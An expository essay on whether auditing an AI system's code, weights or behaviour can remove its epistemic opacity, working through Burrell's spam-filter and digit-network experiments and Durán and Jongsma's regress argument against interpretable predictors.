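# Can auditing an AI system's code or functioning overcome its epistemic opacity?

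## What makes an AI system opaque, and what an audit can inspect

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know, or cannot know, some of its relevant steps. Philosophers of science first used the term for computer simulations. It is now also commonly applied to machine learning, where a program derives its own rule from examples and nobody writes the rule down. One proposed remedy is to audit an AI system's code or how the system functions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, suggested in 2016 that audits could be part of the solution. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, replied that such audits are either unworkable for AI systems or only move the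 problem elsewhere.

The people most affected by an AI system are rarely the ones who built it. Durán and Jongsma discuss an algorithm that detects skin cancer in medical images. A physician can often verify its result but cannot explain how the algorithm reached it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, draw on Maya Krishnan to list the problems that may follow. The physician may have no justification for accepting the result, may miss a bias or a spurious cue behind it, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement between the algorithm and her own judgement. A person whose benefits stop because of a score is in a similar position, but she usually has no second opinion to compare it with. Verma and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes both diagnostic and social welfare systems as high-risk.

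### Opaque to whom, and when

Most later writers start from the definition of epistemic opacity in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

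By this definition, one missing element is enough to make a system opaque, so an audit could teach an inspector a great deal and still leave the system as opaque as before. Humphreys recognized this and noted that readers could construct their own notions of partial and full opacity.

The definition also makes opacity relative to an agent. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that a process is opaque to particular agents in particular situations, so the same classifier can be more opaque to a patient than to the engineer who trained it. Greif takes even "essential" opacity to mean only that an agent has no realistic way to overcome its own limits.

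It is hard to say which elements of a system are "relevant". In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. Greif adds that people come to a model with different interests, and that in many cases no common benchmark settles what they need to know. No human will ever know every multiplication inside a large network, so an audit looks much more promising if it is enough to know which features of a lesion drive the diagnosis.

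Humphreys thought that no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation, because computers work too fast and the computations are too complex. He compared this to large scientific teams, where no one person understands the whole, but held that the sources of opacity in computation are very different. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant. Even a simple sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can go through the log afterwards. The obstacle is the size of the computation. A network with ten million weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) performs at least ten million multiplications to classify an image, if it uses every weight. Someone checking one per second without stopping would need about 116 days, and would confirm only that the computer had multiplied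 correctly, which isn't the main concern.

Humphreys also thought that opacity can be temporary. He wrote that if mathematicians found an exact solution for a model that scientists can now only run numerically, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque.

### Three causes, and which of them disclosure can cure

Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, or the people affected may lack the technical skill to read it. Opacity may also come from machine learning itself, because of what she called a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Training adjusts a very large number of weights together to reduce error, and it does not require any weight or group of weights to correspond to an idea that a person would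 recognise.

Disclosure removes secrecy, at least for readers who can understand what the owner publishes. It does little for readers without the technical skill, who need training or an expert's help. The mismatch remains after both remedies, because even an expert with every document faces it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warn against assuming that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

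Durán and Jongsma, like Creel, set secrecy and lack of skill aside and write about the mismatch. That is reasonable in philosophy, but in practice the causes of opacity occur together. A benefits claimant cannot find out whether the model that scored her is intelligible until someone lifts the secrecy.

Burrell proposed regulation, audits, open-source alternatives, public education, and making programmers more aware of what their code can do. Open source addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of skill, which leaves audits as the main remedy for the mismatch.

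### Why the program text is only part of the system

Following a model's development from the start helps show what an audit of its code could find. To build a skin-lesion classifier, developers write a program with two parts. The first runs a series of calculations that turn the numbers in an image into a score for each diagnosis. The second adjusts the weights, which are numbers used in those calculations. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are worthless.

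The developers then feed in an image whose correct label they already know. The program computes its scores, measures how far they are from the label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this for thousands of images, usually many times over. Afterwards the developers freeze the weights and measure accuracy on a separate set of labelled images. The hospital receives the chain of arithmetic with its final weights and doesn't need the procedure that adjusted them.

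The perceptron, a very simple network that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, shows the consequence in miniature. With two inputs, each either 0 or 1, its rule is:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and θ is a threshold that training can also adjust. If both weights are 1 and θ is 1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If θ is lowered to 0.5, it computes OR. The program text is the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only the text would learn that the device compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but not which function it computes. That depends on numbers that came from the training examples.

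If a model has only three weights, reading them is enough to see how it works. A deep network may have millions, in many layers, and the effect of each weight depends on the values of the others. Creel observes that someone with the input and the weights could, at least for a smaller network, trace the response of every artificial neuron through to the final classification, but would still not know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel therefore distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning, which experts understand well, from the one the system has learned, which they often do not.

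Hatherley and colleagues take a related distinction from Anders Søgaard, based on what the expert cannot explain. *Training opacity* means she cannot explain how the data produced the model's weights. Small changes in the data, or even in the order in which the program receives them, can lead to a different model. *Inference opacity* means she cannot explain why the trained model gives a particular output for a given input. Publishing the training data and the learning program is not guaranteed to remove either kind of opacity.

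### Code, behaviour and internal functions

An auditor can therefore examine at least three things. A *code audit* inspects the program text that people wrote. A *behavioural audit* tests which outputs the system gives for which inputs, without looking inside. A *functional audit* tries to explain what the parts of the system compute and how they produce a result together.

Code audits are useful because programmers make mistakes, but people reading the code can miss even ordinary errors. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages. A discrepancy between the outputs exposed numerical integration errors that cosmologists had not known about.

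The best-known behavioural audit concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied the scores and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues cite this as one of the cases that prompted calls for AI audits. Such a finding can matter a great deal to the people scored, but it does not show how the score is produced.

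Other work examines a network's internal functions. To find out what an image network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, Google researchers started with random noise and altered it step by step to raise the network's dumbbell score. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers suspected that few of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel doubts that the arms were plainly a mistake, given what dumbbells are for, but agrees that the pattern would have been hard to spot from correct classifications alone.

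Burrell proposed audits "of the code itself and, more importantly, of the algorithm's functioning". "Functioning" can mean what the system does or how its inner workings produce the result. In the first sense, she is asking for a behavioural audit, and nobody doubts that such tests can be run. Durán and Jongsma use a strict version of the second sense. They speak of *surveying* the code and the functioning, which means following the process closely enough to check it for oneself, and call this "inherently unviable". They then consider a higher-level audit of "algorithmic functions", which would report how the system obtained its results, and reply that this moves the problem elsewhere. Both objections concern audits of how the system works rather than tests of inputs against outputs, so a defender of behavioural audits could accept them and keep testing. But she could not claim that the tests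 remove opacity in Humphreys's sense, because that would require knowledge of the process itself.

Creel's own scheme draws different distinctions, and her terms can be confusing here. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, including how its parts relate. *Run transparency* is knowledge of a particular run, including its hardware and data. Some of what a functional audit looks for therefore counts as structural transparency in her scheme. A person can have any one of the three without the others. For example, someone who fully understands the algorithm and code of a balloon-borne telescope could not tell from them that cosmic rays had flipped bits in its electronics.

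Problems in the data can be hidden in the same way. Creel's example is a recidivism score that uses prior arrests. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the data will be biased, and an auditor who looks only at the algorithm or the code will not find the bias. She has to know how the records were collected and how the software uses them.

### What access allows

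What an auditor can do depends on how much access the system's owner gives her. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access by the specific things each one provides. With *black-box access*, the auditor can choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs. With *white-box access*, she also has the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter a result. She can also train the model further to see what behavior emerges. *Grey-box access* lies between the two, and may include only the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Another arrangement lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights, which partly addresses an owner's fear of leaks.

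Casper and colleagues classify source code separately, under *outside-the-box access*, along with documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. This fits the perceptron, where the code describes how developers made and run the model, but the learned rule is in the weights.

The classification also has political consequences. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit if the choice is between reading the source code and testing the model, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights.

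White-box access does not end opacity either. It removes secrecy for the auditor by letting her inspect every number in the model, but she still faces the mismatch that Burrell described. Whether she can use those numbers to explain the model depends on her methods.

### Removing opacity and justifying trust

An auditor who arrived at such an account would know whether the system is still opaque to her, but a physician mostly wants to know whether to believe the diagnosis. Answering either question does not settle the other. Hatherley and colleagues report the objection that an explanation of how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to accept the output. Even a fully legible rule may be a bad one. Greif describes a further gap between seeing how a model operates and seeing what it represents. A dermatologist with a complete account of the arithmetic might still not know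 whether the pattern the model picks out has anything to do with cancer.

People also rely on instruments they do not understand. Humphreys mentions the old question of whether users must know what happens between an instrument's input and output to know that its display is accurate. Durán and Jongsma think that users of medical AI need not, because evidence that an algorithm is reliable can justify belief in its results while the algorithm stays opaque. They add that a justified belief does not by itself settle what the physician should do for the patient. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree with much of the pessimism about explanations, also allow that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians decide when to accept or override its output.

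A behavioural audit might therefore increase trust considerably without making the system any less opaque. A successful functional audit could show a physician exactly how a classifier produces its outputs, and that explanation could be an excellent reason to stop using it.

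## A spam filter whose every weight can be read

Burrell's proposal came out of a small experiment in her 2016 paper, where this debate starts. She varied the inputs to two simple classifiers and examined the resulting weights, which she called a "lightweight" code audit. One classifier separates spam from other email, and the other recognises handwritten digits. Both came from Andrew Ng's online course on machine learning, so anyone can repeat most of what she did. The spam filter is about as easy a case as an auditor could hope for, because it isn't secret and its rule consists of 1,899 word weights and a threshold.

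### How the filter scores an email

The course handout, *Programming Exercise 6*, gives the procedure. The code first puts the email into lower case, strips out the HTML tags, replaces every web address with the same marker and cuts words down to their stems, so that "discounts" and "discounted" both become "discount". It then looks up each stem in a dictionary of 1,899 entries, which contains every word that occurs at least 100 times in the spam corpus, and skips any that isn't there. For each entry, it records 1 if the word occurs in the email, however many times, and 0 if it doesn't.

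The classifier then computes a weighted sum, as the perceptron does, but with 1,899 inputs instead of two:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

If the score is above a threshold, the filter labels the email as spam. Training sets the weights and the threshold together, using 4,000 correctly labelled emails. The method, a support vector machine, looks for the weights that separate spam from other email by the widest margin. The filter classifies about 98.5% of 1,000 further emails correctly.

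Burrell published the weights of the most influential words, including "our" (0.500810), "click" (0.464474) and "visit" (0.369730). The table below uses these three weights and her weight for "Nigeria". The threshold of 1 is illustrative, not the value that training produced.

| Dictionary words in the email | Score | Result if the threshold were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| our, click, visit | 1.335014 | spam |
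| our, click, visit, Nigeria | 1.333153 | spam |
| our, visit | 0.870540 | not spam |

Real emails contain more words than this. The handout's sample email, a short message about web hosting, matches 45 dictionary entries. But the arithmetic is the same, and a patient person could do it on paper.

### What the weight of "Nigeria" settled

In Burrell's filter, the word "Nigeria" alone would not send an honest correspondent's email to the spam folder, even though scams that claim to come from there are notorious. The word has a weight of −0.001861, which is nearly neutral and slightly in the email's favour. The weight of "click" is about 250 times as large. Because the filter only adds up weights, including "Nigeria" lowers the score by 0.001861 whatever the other words are. It could change the result only for an email already within that distance of the threshold.

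This finding is strong for one filter but doesn't carry over to others. The research group AlgorithmWatch sent a few hundred test emails to inboxes at five providers, as it reports in *Spam filters are efficient and uncontroversial. Until you look at them*. Microsoft Outlook sent a Nigerian student's internship application to the spam folder, but delivered it to the inbox when the testers removed the word "Nigeria". The default rules of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, also list the word as a sign of spam.

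Even for Burrell's own filter, an auditor can learn less from the weight on "Nigeria" than it seems. Ng's exercise uses part of a public collection of emails that SpamAssassin released. AlgorithmWatch found 59 emails from Nigerians among the collection's 1,397 spam messages and none among the legitimate ones. If the part that Ng used is similar, coming from Nigeria was correlated with being spam, yet the word got almost no weight. This can happen because training adjusts all the weights together, so "Nigeria" adds nothing if other words in the same emails are enough to identify them as spam. The audit therefore shows that the name does no harm, but not that the filter is fair to Nigerian senders, whose genuine emails may share phrases with the scams. To test that, an auditor would need genuine emails from Nigerians, and the public collection has none.

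### A scam the filter caught for the wrong reasons

Burrell also tried the filter on a scam email. The filter classed it as spam until she removed "please" and the mentions of money, and the words that would make a human reader suspicious did not affect the result.

The weights show how this happened. *Spam Classification* (2018), a blog post that works through the same exercise in different software, gives "please" a weight of about 0.26 and "dollar" about 0.32. Removing both words from an email lowers its score by about 0.58, which is more than "our" contributes. A person recognises this kind of scam by its story, in which a stranger offers a fortune but needs a favour first. The filter records only which words are present, so it cannot use the story, and shuffling the email's words would not change the score.

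Burrell could therefore explain the result completely, but the explanation gave no reason to trust the filter. It reached the right answer because the message used ordinary polite words and mentioned a currency. A scammer with the list of weights would know which words to leave out, and an honest person's polite request for payment would be more likely to be marked as spam than she had reason to expect.

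Some of the weights are also hard to interpret, even though anyone can read them. The sixth largest belongs to "basenumb", which seems to come from "base" followed by digits. In the handout's own example, a number standing alone becomes "number", while "EC2", the name of an Amazon service, becomes "ecnumb". A likely source of "basenumb" is therefore "base64", a common way of encoding email attachments, but Burrell took it to stand for numbers in general.

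"Nbsp" is the HTML code for a space, and it remains in the text because the clean-up step removes only tags. "Lo" and "ga" are both among the fifteen entries with the most weight but have no obvious meaning. In the blog post's version, each has nearly as much weight as "please".

An auditor has to read the clean-up code to make sense of such entries, and reading code can also reveal mistakes. *Spam Classification* contains one. The dictionary numbers its words from 1, but Python, the language of the post, numbers the places in a list from 0. The function that converts a new email doesn't adjust for this, so each word switches on the entry for the next word in the dictionary, and the filter would add the wrong weight. The mistake doesn't show up in the post's test accuracy of 98.9%, because the test emails came already converted, and it doesn't show up in the list of weights either.

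### Two digit recognisers from one program

Burrell's second classifier is a small neural network. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), from the same blog, describes its structure. The input is a 20-by-20-pixel picture of a digit, which gives 400 brightness values. These feed 25 intermediate, or "hidden", units, which feed ten outputs, one for each digit. Including a constant term for each hidden unit and output, the network has 10,285 weights.

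Burrell trained the network twice with the same code and data and got different weights, because training starts from random weights, here between −0.12 and 0.12. Part of the difference may be only in the order of the hidden units. Swapping all the incoming and outgoing weights of two hidden units leaves every output unchanged, and 25 units can be ordered in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways. But the networks' outputs can also differ. According to *Neural Networks Learning*, accuracy on the training images is about 95% and varies by about one percentage point with the random start.

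The spam filter is different, because a linear support vector machine has a single best set of word weights for given data and settings. The blog post's retrained filter gave "our" a weight of 0.500614 and "click" a weight of 0.465916, almost exactly Burrell's figures. However, simple models don't always produce the same weights when retrained. *Problem Set 1* (2012), a university assignment, has students train a perceptron on the same emails, taken in a fixed order so that their results will agree.

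The hidden units are also much harder to read than the word weights. One can display the 400 weights that lead into a hidden unit as a picture. The blog post describes the results as rough detectors of strokes and other patterns. Burrell did not see the units dividing the task in a way a person would recognise, such as one unit for a horizontal bar and another for a closed loop. Both descriptions come from looking at pictures, and neither lets a reader predict what the network will do with a badly written 7.

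A code auditor who had approved the program and the training images would have approved both of Burrell's networks without seeing either. She needs to inspect the weights in use, and the new ones after each retraining.

### Burrell's case against code audits, and for audits

Burrell drew much of this conclusion herself, five years before Durán and Jongsma objected to surveying code. She warned that people who call for auditing code by reading it may underestimate how long it takes to untangle an algorithm inside a complicated software system. That problem applies to any large program, but she also raised one specific to machine learning. The code may be clear and the data understandable, but complexity arises when the two interact in training, so someone who studies them separately can miss it.

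The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a guide to auditing social media platforms, takes a compatible view. It recommends code audits to find out what an algorithm is for and, with machine learning, what objective it is trained on. It warns that an algorithm's effects are hard to see in its code, and that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of their platform works.

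Burrell was also unimpressed by short explanations. If an email service showed its users the ten most heavily weighted words behind each decision, she thought the list would be incomplete at best, and at worst "false reassurance". The handout's sample email matches 45 of the spam filter's entries, so a list of ten would leave out 35, and many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. The reassurance would be false if users concluded that they now knew how the filter works. Someone told that the filter caught a scam because of the words "please" and "dollar" might well find that sensible and suppose that the filter can recognise fraud.

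She still recommended audits, as one of several remedies. In her paper's closing passage, which DataEthics reproduces in a summary also titled *How the machine ‘thinks’*, she wrote that alleviating the problems of opaque classification "will not be accomplished by a single tool or process". The right combination depends on the application. She wanted lawyers, social scientists and domain experts to work with computer scientists, and she also wanted input from the public, who may notice discrimination that the experts miss.

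Her aim in that passage is fair classification, and the verb she uses is "alleviate". This does not require an auditor to follow every step of the computation. If an audit of functioning finds that a filter rejects legitimate mail from one country, the audit is useful even if nobody can explain the weights. Her position is therefore easier to defend against the charge of impossibility than a promise to make the system transparent would be. Her own audit covered both senses of "functioning", since she read weights and edited emails to see what would change.

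### What would survive at a larger scale

Reading the spam filter's weights removes most of the opacity that matters. An auditor can reproduce any decision, say what would have reversed it, and state a word's effect across all emails, because each weight belongs to one word and has the same effect everywhere. A model with billions of weights lacks both properties. It converts the name "Nigeria" into a string of numbers, which many layers combine with the rest of the text. No single weight gives the name's effect, which may differ between a job application and a news report.

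Reading the human-written code is worthwhile for a model of any size, because even a large model depends on ordinary programs to prepare its inputs, and those programs can contain bugs. Having the weights is also still somewhat useful, because the auditor can rerun a decision and check that the model she tested is the one in use.

Auditors can also still edit the input and watch the output. AlgorithmWatch caught Outlook this way without ever seeing its weights. *Inside the black box* gives another example, Twitter's photo-cropping tool, which Twitter withdrew after researchers tested its results in 2021 and found that it consistently favoured white faces in previews. Kroll (2018) goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that people can always understand a software system at a higher level, through its design and goals and through its inputs and outputs. That may be enough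 for many complaints about discrimination. But input-output tests give weaker evidence than Burrell had. Her weight for "Nigeria" covered every possible email, while the Outlook result covers only the emails that AlgorithmWatch sent. Outlook was also the only provider where the team could identify the trigger words.

Tests of this kind also depend on what the auditor already suspects. AlgorithmWatch tried "Nigeria" because it had a reason to. An auditor with 1,899 labelled weights can sort the list and find entries she had no reason to suspect, such as "lo", which hardly anyone testing emails by hand would have thought to try.

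## The argument that an audit only moves the problem to a higher level

The weights of a classifier that diagnoses skin lesions aren't labelled, so an auditor usually relies on a second procedure to describe how it works in terms a dermatologist would recognise. Durán and Jongsma based their 2021 argument on this arrangement, calling the classifier A and the second procedure P, an "interpretable predictor". P consists of procedures that each describe relations among variables inside A and entail A's results. For skin cancer, P would connect the size, shape and colour of a mole with outputs such as "melanoma" or "basal cell carcinoma".

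Their argument has six steps:

1. No person or group of people can survey A.
2. An auditor who wants to know how A reaches its results must therefore rely on P.
3. P gives her a reason to believe something about A's workings only if P is itself transparent.
4. P is another algorithm, and for all she knows it is as opaque as A. If she uses a further predictor to show that P is transparent, step 3 applies to that predictor too.
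5. P therefore never gives her a genuine reason to believe that she has interpreted A, or to trust its results.
6. An audit at the level of "algorithmic functions" is in the same position as P.

Durán and Jongsma still think that other evidence can justify trust in A. They argue against the idea that looking inside A, directly or through P, could do so.

### Why people cannot survey the classifier

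To support step 1, Durán and Jongsma imagine halting the program at an arbitrary point. They claim that nobody could say what state it was in before the halt, predict its later states, or even account for its variables at that moment. People have limited memory, calculate slowly and make mistakes, and the algorithms are extremely complex.

The claim about the moment of the halt is too strong. Programmers often halt programs to read the variables, and an auditor with white-box access could print every activation in A. But she could not keep millions of numbers in mind or say what they stand for. She could do both with Burrell's spam filter. If the filter stopped after the thousandth dictionary entry, its state would be little more than a running total and a place in the list. The halted program therefore shows that people cannot follow a system when it is too large, which leaves small systems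 open to inspection.

Durán and Jongsma add that programmers do not fully know their own systems. One reason is *information hiding*, an idea they take from Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute, which means that a designer working at one level leaves out details that matter only at a lower level. For example, someone who writes a program to display blood-test results doesn't need to know how the computer stores the haemoglobin value. Durán and Jongsma call this kind of ignorance *methodological* opacity and distinguish it from epistemic opacity. They also attribute it to the number of lines of code and to teams whose members program in different styles.

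Information hiding gives step 1 little support, because the programmer could look up how the computer stores the number. It also counts against step 6, because she knows, without having surveyed the levels below, that her program displays the haemoglobin value. Engineers can rely on such knowledge because somebody specified what each lower layer should do and somebody tested it. Nobody wrote a specification for the layers inside A, since training produced them. This difference between ordinary software and a trained network is a better argument for Durán and Jongsma's position than information hiding.

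A more exact reason for thinking that people cannot check large programs comes from Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, who wrote about scientific software in general. A program branches when it tests a condition, such as whether a mass is below 10 units, and continues differently depending on the answer. Each two-way branch doubles the number of possible routes through the program, so n independent branches in a row give:

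number of paths = 2ⁿ

Symons and Horner estimate that typical software has about one such branch for every ten lines. The table shows how long it would take to test every path at one per second without a break.

| Lines of code | Branches (n) | Paths | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 200 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 300 | 30 | about 1.07 × 10⁹ | 34 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10²² years |

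Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 300 lines of code, which they think a team could test in five to ten years. They give 2³⁰ as roughly 10⁸, but it is about 10⁹, so the limit should be nearer 280 lines. The correction makes little difference if, as they say, almost all modern scientific systems have more than 50,000 lines.

However, a program can have an enormous number of paths and still be easy to understand. Suppose someone wrote Burrell's filter with one branch per dictionary word, and each branch added that word's weight if the email contained it. The filter would have 2¹⁸⁹⁹ paths, but nobody would need to follow them all, because each word adds the same amount whatever the other words are. Symons and Horner asked how errors are distributed across a program, which is a different problem from understanding its rule.

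In a common design for deep networks, each artificial neuron outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum, which amounts to a branch. A hundred such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of branches. Surveying them all is hopeless, and an auditor can't check each neuron separately instead, because the effect of one neuron depends on what the others are doing.

### Whether "unviable" means impossible or too expensive

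Symons and Horner call exhaustive testing intractable "for practical reasons". Humphreys took a similar view in 2004, in a passage quoted by Durán (2025) in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Humphreys wrote that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. He concluded that all opacity in this area came from practical constraints, though he thought humans could not get around them. Durán makes a stronger claim than Humphreys, calling the surveying of algorithms "in principle, unrealizable".

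For a very large network, it makes no practical difference whether a full survey is impossible or would merely take 10²² years. The difference matters more for systems that engineers can keep small. Symons and Horner point out that typical pacemaker software is designed to have very few paths, because an untested path might send the heart into fibrillation. Some experimental pacemakers that people can control over the internet have far too many paths to test, so someone chose internet control over full testing. A better method can also reduce the work required. For very small networks, researchers have proved theorems that cover every input without checking each one.

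Durán and Jongsma define black boxes as algorithms that humans cannot survey. This partly protects step 1, because a neural network that people can survey would not count as a black box. But they also call surveying the code and functioning of "AI systems" "inherently unviable", without qualification, and the spam filter is a counterexample to that claim. Step 1 still holds if A is a large image classifier.

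### Whether the predictor has to be transparent

Most of the argument depends on step 3. In its defense, Durán and Jongsma argue that after using P, the supporter of transparency has "a very appealing visual output", such as a heatmap or a decision tree, and a belief that it represents the inside of A. But P might have left out variables that matter or produced biased clusters, so they conclude that she must first show that P is transparent.

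P may well be wrong about A, but making P transparent would not reveal whether it is. Suppose P is a one-page decision tree with five questions about a mole. Anyone can follow the tree, so it meets the demand in step 3. But the auditor has no reason yet to think A's diagnoses depend on the same five questions, so she has to compare the tree with A. If the tree passes a rigorous comparison, it doesn't matter whether she understands the software that produced it. Similarly, someone who hears that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can check this by multiplying, without knowing how anyone found the factors.

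She therefore needs to understand what P claims about A and have evidence of P's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what A computes. Transparency in the procedure that generated P might help her find mistakes, but it isn't necessary.

Heatmaps are harder to check than decision trees. A tree gives its own diagnosis for every lesion, which the auditor can compare with A's. A heatmap, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most influenced A but gives no diagnosis. To test it, the auditor has to run a further check, for example by covering the marked area and running A again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, complains that such maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

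Durán and Jongsma's suspicion is well founded here, because many users will never run the extra test. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. This counts against those methods, but it also shows that testing a bad P on an untrained model can expose it without another P to explain it.

If P is much simpler than A, the regress ends quickly. People can understand a five-question decision tree without a second predictor, so the only remaining doubt is whether P is faithful to A. Simplicity can make that doubt worse, because five questions may leave out much of what A does. Rudin argues that post hoc explanations, which people construct for a model after training, must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Her objection applies even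 when P is fully understandable, and it is harder to answer than the regress.

### A predictor that agrees with the classifier on 950 cases out of 1,000

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 images at random from a hospital's files and runs both A and P on each. A and P agree on whether the lesion is a melanoma in 950 of them. Without examining the inner workings of either, she can then be 95% confident that P would match A on about 93.5% to 96.2% of images from the same source.

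The value of that result depends on how often A diagnoses melanoma. If A flags only 50 of the 1,000 lesions, a useless P that always answers "not melanoma" would also agree with it on 950. If A flags 500, that P would agree on only 500, so agreement on 950 shows that P reproduces much of the distinction A makes. The auditor should therefore measure agreement separately for the lesions A flags and those it doesn't.

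Even then, P may give the wrong explanation for A's diagnoses. Suppose P's rule depends on the size of the lesion, and the hospital's staff usually place a ruler beside large lesions before photographing them. A might have learned to respond to the ruler. P and A would still give the same diagnosis for most photographs, and the 50 on which they differ might show large lesions without a ruler and small ones with one. To test this, the auditor can edit the ruler out of some photographs and run A again. If A's diagnosis changes while the lesion stays the same, size cannot be the whole explanation.

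Durán mentions a well-known case of this kind, in which a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It comes from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour around a single input with a simpler model. They had chosen training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, describes explanations from such secondary models as "best guesses" about how the original reaches its decisions. The researchers could tell that the guess was right in this case because they had selected the photographs so that the classifier would learn to rely on snow.

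P's rate of agreement with A is also different from its accuracy. If A diagnoses 900 of the 1,000 lesions correctly, P could be correct on anywhere from 850 to 950, depending on how many of their disagreements are on lesions A gets right. If P is correct on 950, the hospital would do better to use P instead of A.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Humphreys argued that one egregious error can undermine a claim that an algorithm is reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge to his own view. The same problem applies to P. If all 50 disagreements concerned patients with dark skin, P would describe A well for most patients but badly for a group that an auditor has particular reason to worry about.

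### An audit that uses no predictor

A behavioural audit of A might compare its diagnoses with biopsy results. This comparison requires no claim about A's inner workings and does not use P, so the regress in steps 3 and 4 never begins. Durán and Jongsma themselves count comparison with experimental data as evidence that an algorithm is reliable.

But a behavioural audit uses tools of its own, such as a *test harness*, a program that automatically runs tests on another program. The harness is software too, so someone has to test it, and Symons and Horner argue that it generally faces the same limits as the program under test. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to test every path, but much less so for an auditor who wants A's error rate, because her harness only has to submit images, record diagnoses and count matches. She can check its count by hand on a few dozen cases.

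The labels can cause more trouble than the harness. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to follow the same widely accepted definition, but most versions of it left out urine output, the part that best predicts how patients fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. Two audits could therefore report the same accuracy for predictions of different conditions. Pierce and colleagues want developers to state exactly what their terms mean, which they call *semantic transparency*. People can check these definitions because they are short enough to read.

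Tests also provide little evidence about conditions that nobody has tried. The maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a velocity in a number format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. Durán, who describes the case, thinks that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code against its specification, would have caught the error. If he is right, inspecting the code would have revealed a fault that had not shown up in the software's past performance.

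### Audits of functions, and Kroll's reply

Durán and Jongsma devote only a few sentences to step 6. They offer no separate argument that an audit of functions "displaces the problem to a higher level of analysis", so this objection is only as strong as the objection to P.

Suppose a functional audit reports that one group of neurons in A detects irregular borders and that later layers combine this information with colour. The auditor can switch off that group and see whether A stops responding to borders while still responding to colour. She might find that the account is wrong or holds only for some images. Either way, she has tested a claim about A's functions without following every multiplication or needing a third algorithm to verify it.

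Durán and Jongsma also read Burrell as proposing transparency through "feature extraction", which removes features that make no difference to the classification. This would produce a simpler classifier, and if the hospital used it, there would be no gap between the model and its explanation. Durán and Jongsma object to interpretable models for a different reason, which is that they suspect such models would defeat the purpose of using AI. Mishra notes that researchers disagree about whether interpretable models can match deep networks, but he doubts that such models can do so for tasks such as classifying images.

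Kroll thinks that people should look to a system's design and behaviour to understand it, so he rejects the idea that moving to a higher level is a retreat. An auditor should ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know that the system meets its goals. Kroll calls the supposed inscrutability of computer systems a "category error", because it directs attention to a tool's machinery and away from the people who chose to use it. He regards it as malpractice to apply machine learning to data without considering what the model ought to capture. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) similarly argue that transparency can be defined at different levels of abstraction.

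Kroll concedes that audits can never guarantee a complete account of a system's mechanism, so he disagrees with Durán and Jongsma more about the importance of step 1 than about step 1 itself. He is persuasive on responsibility. If a hospital bought A without testing it on patients like its own, a regulator could fault the hospital without knowing anything about A's neurons.

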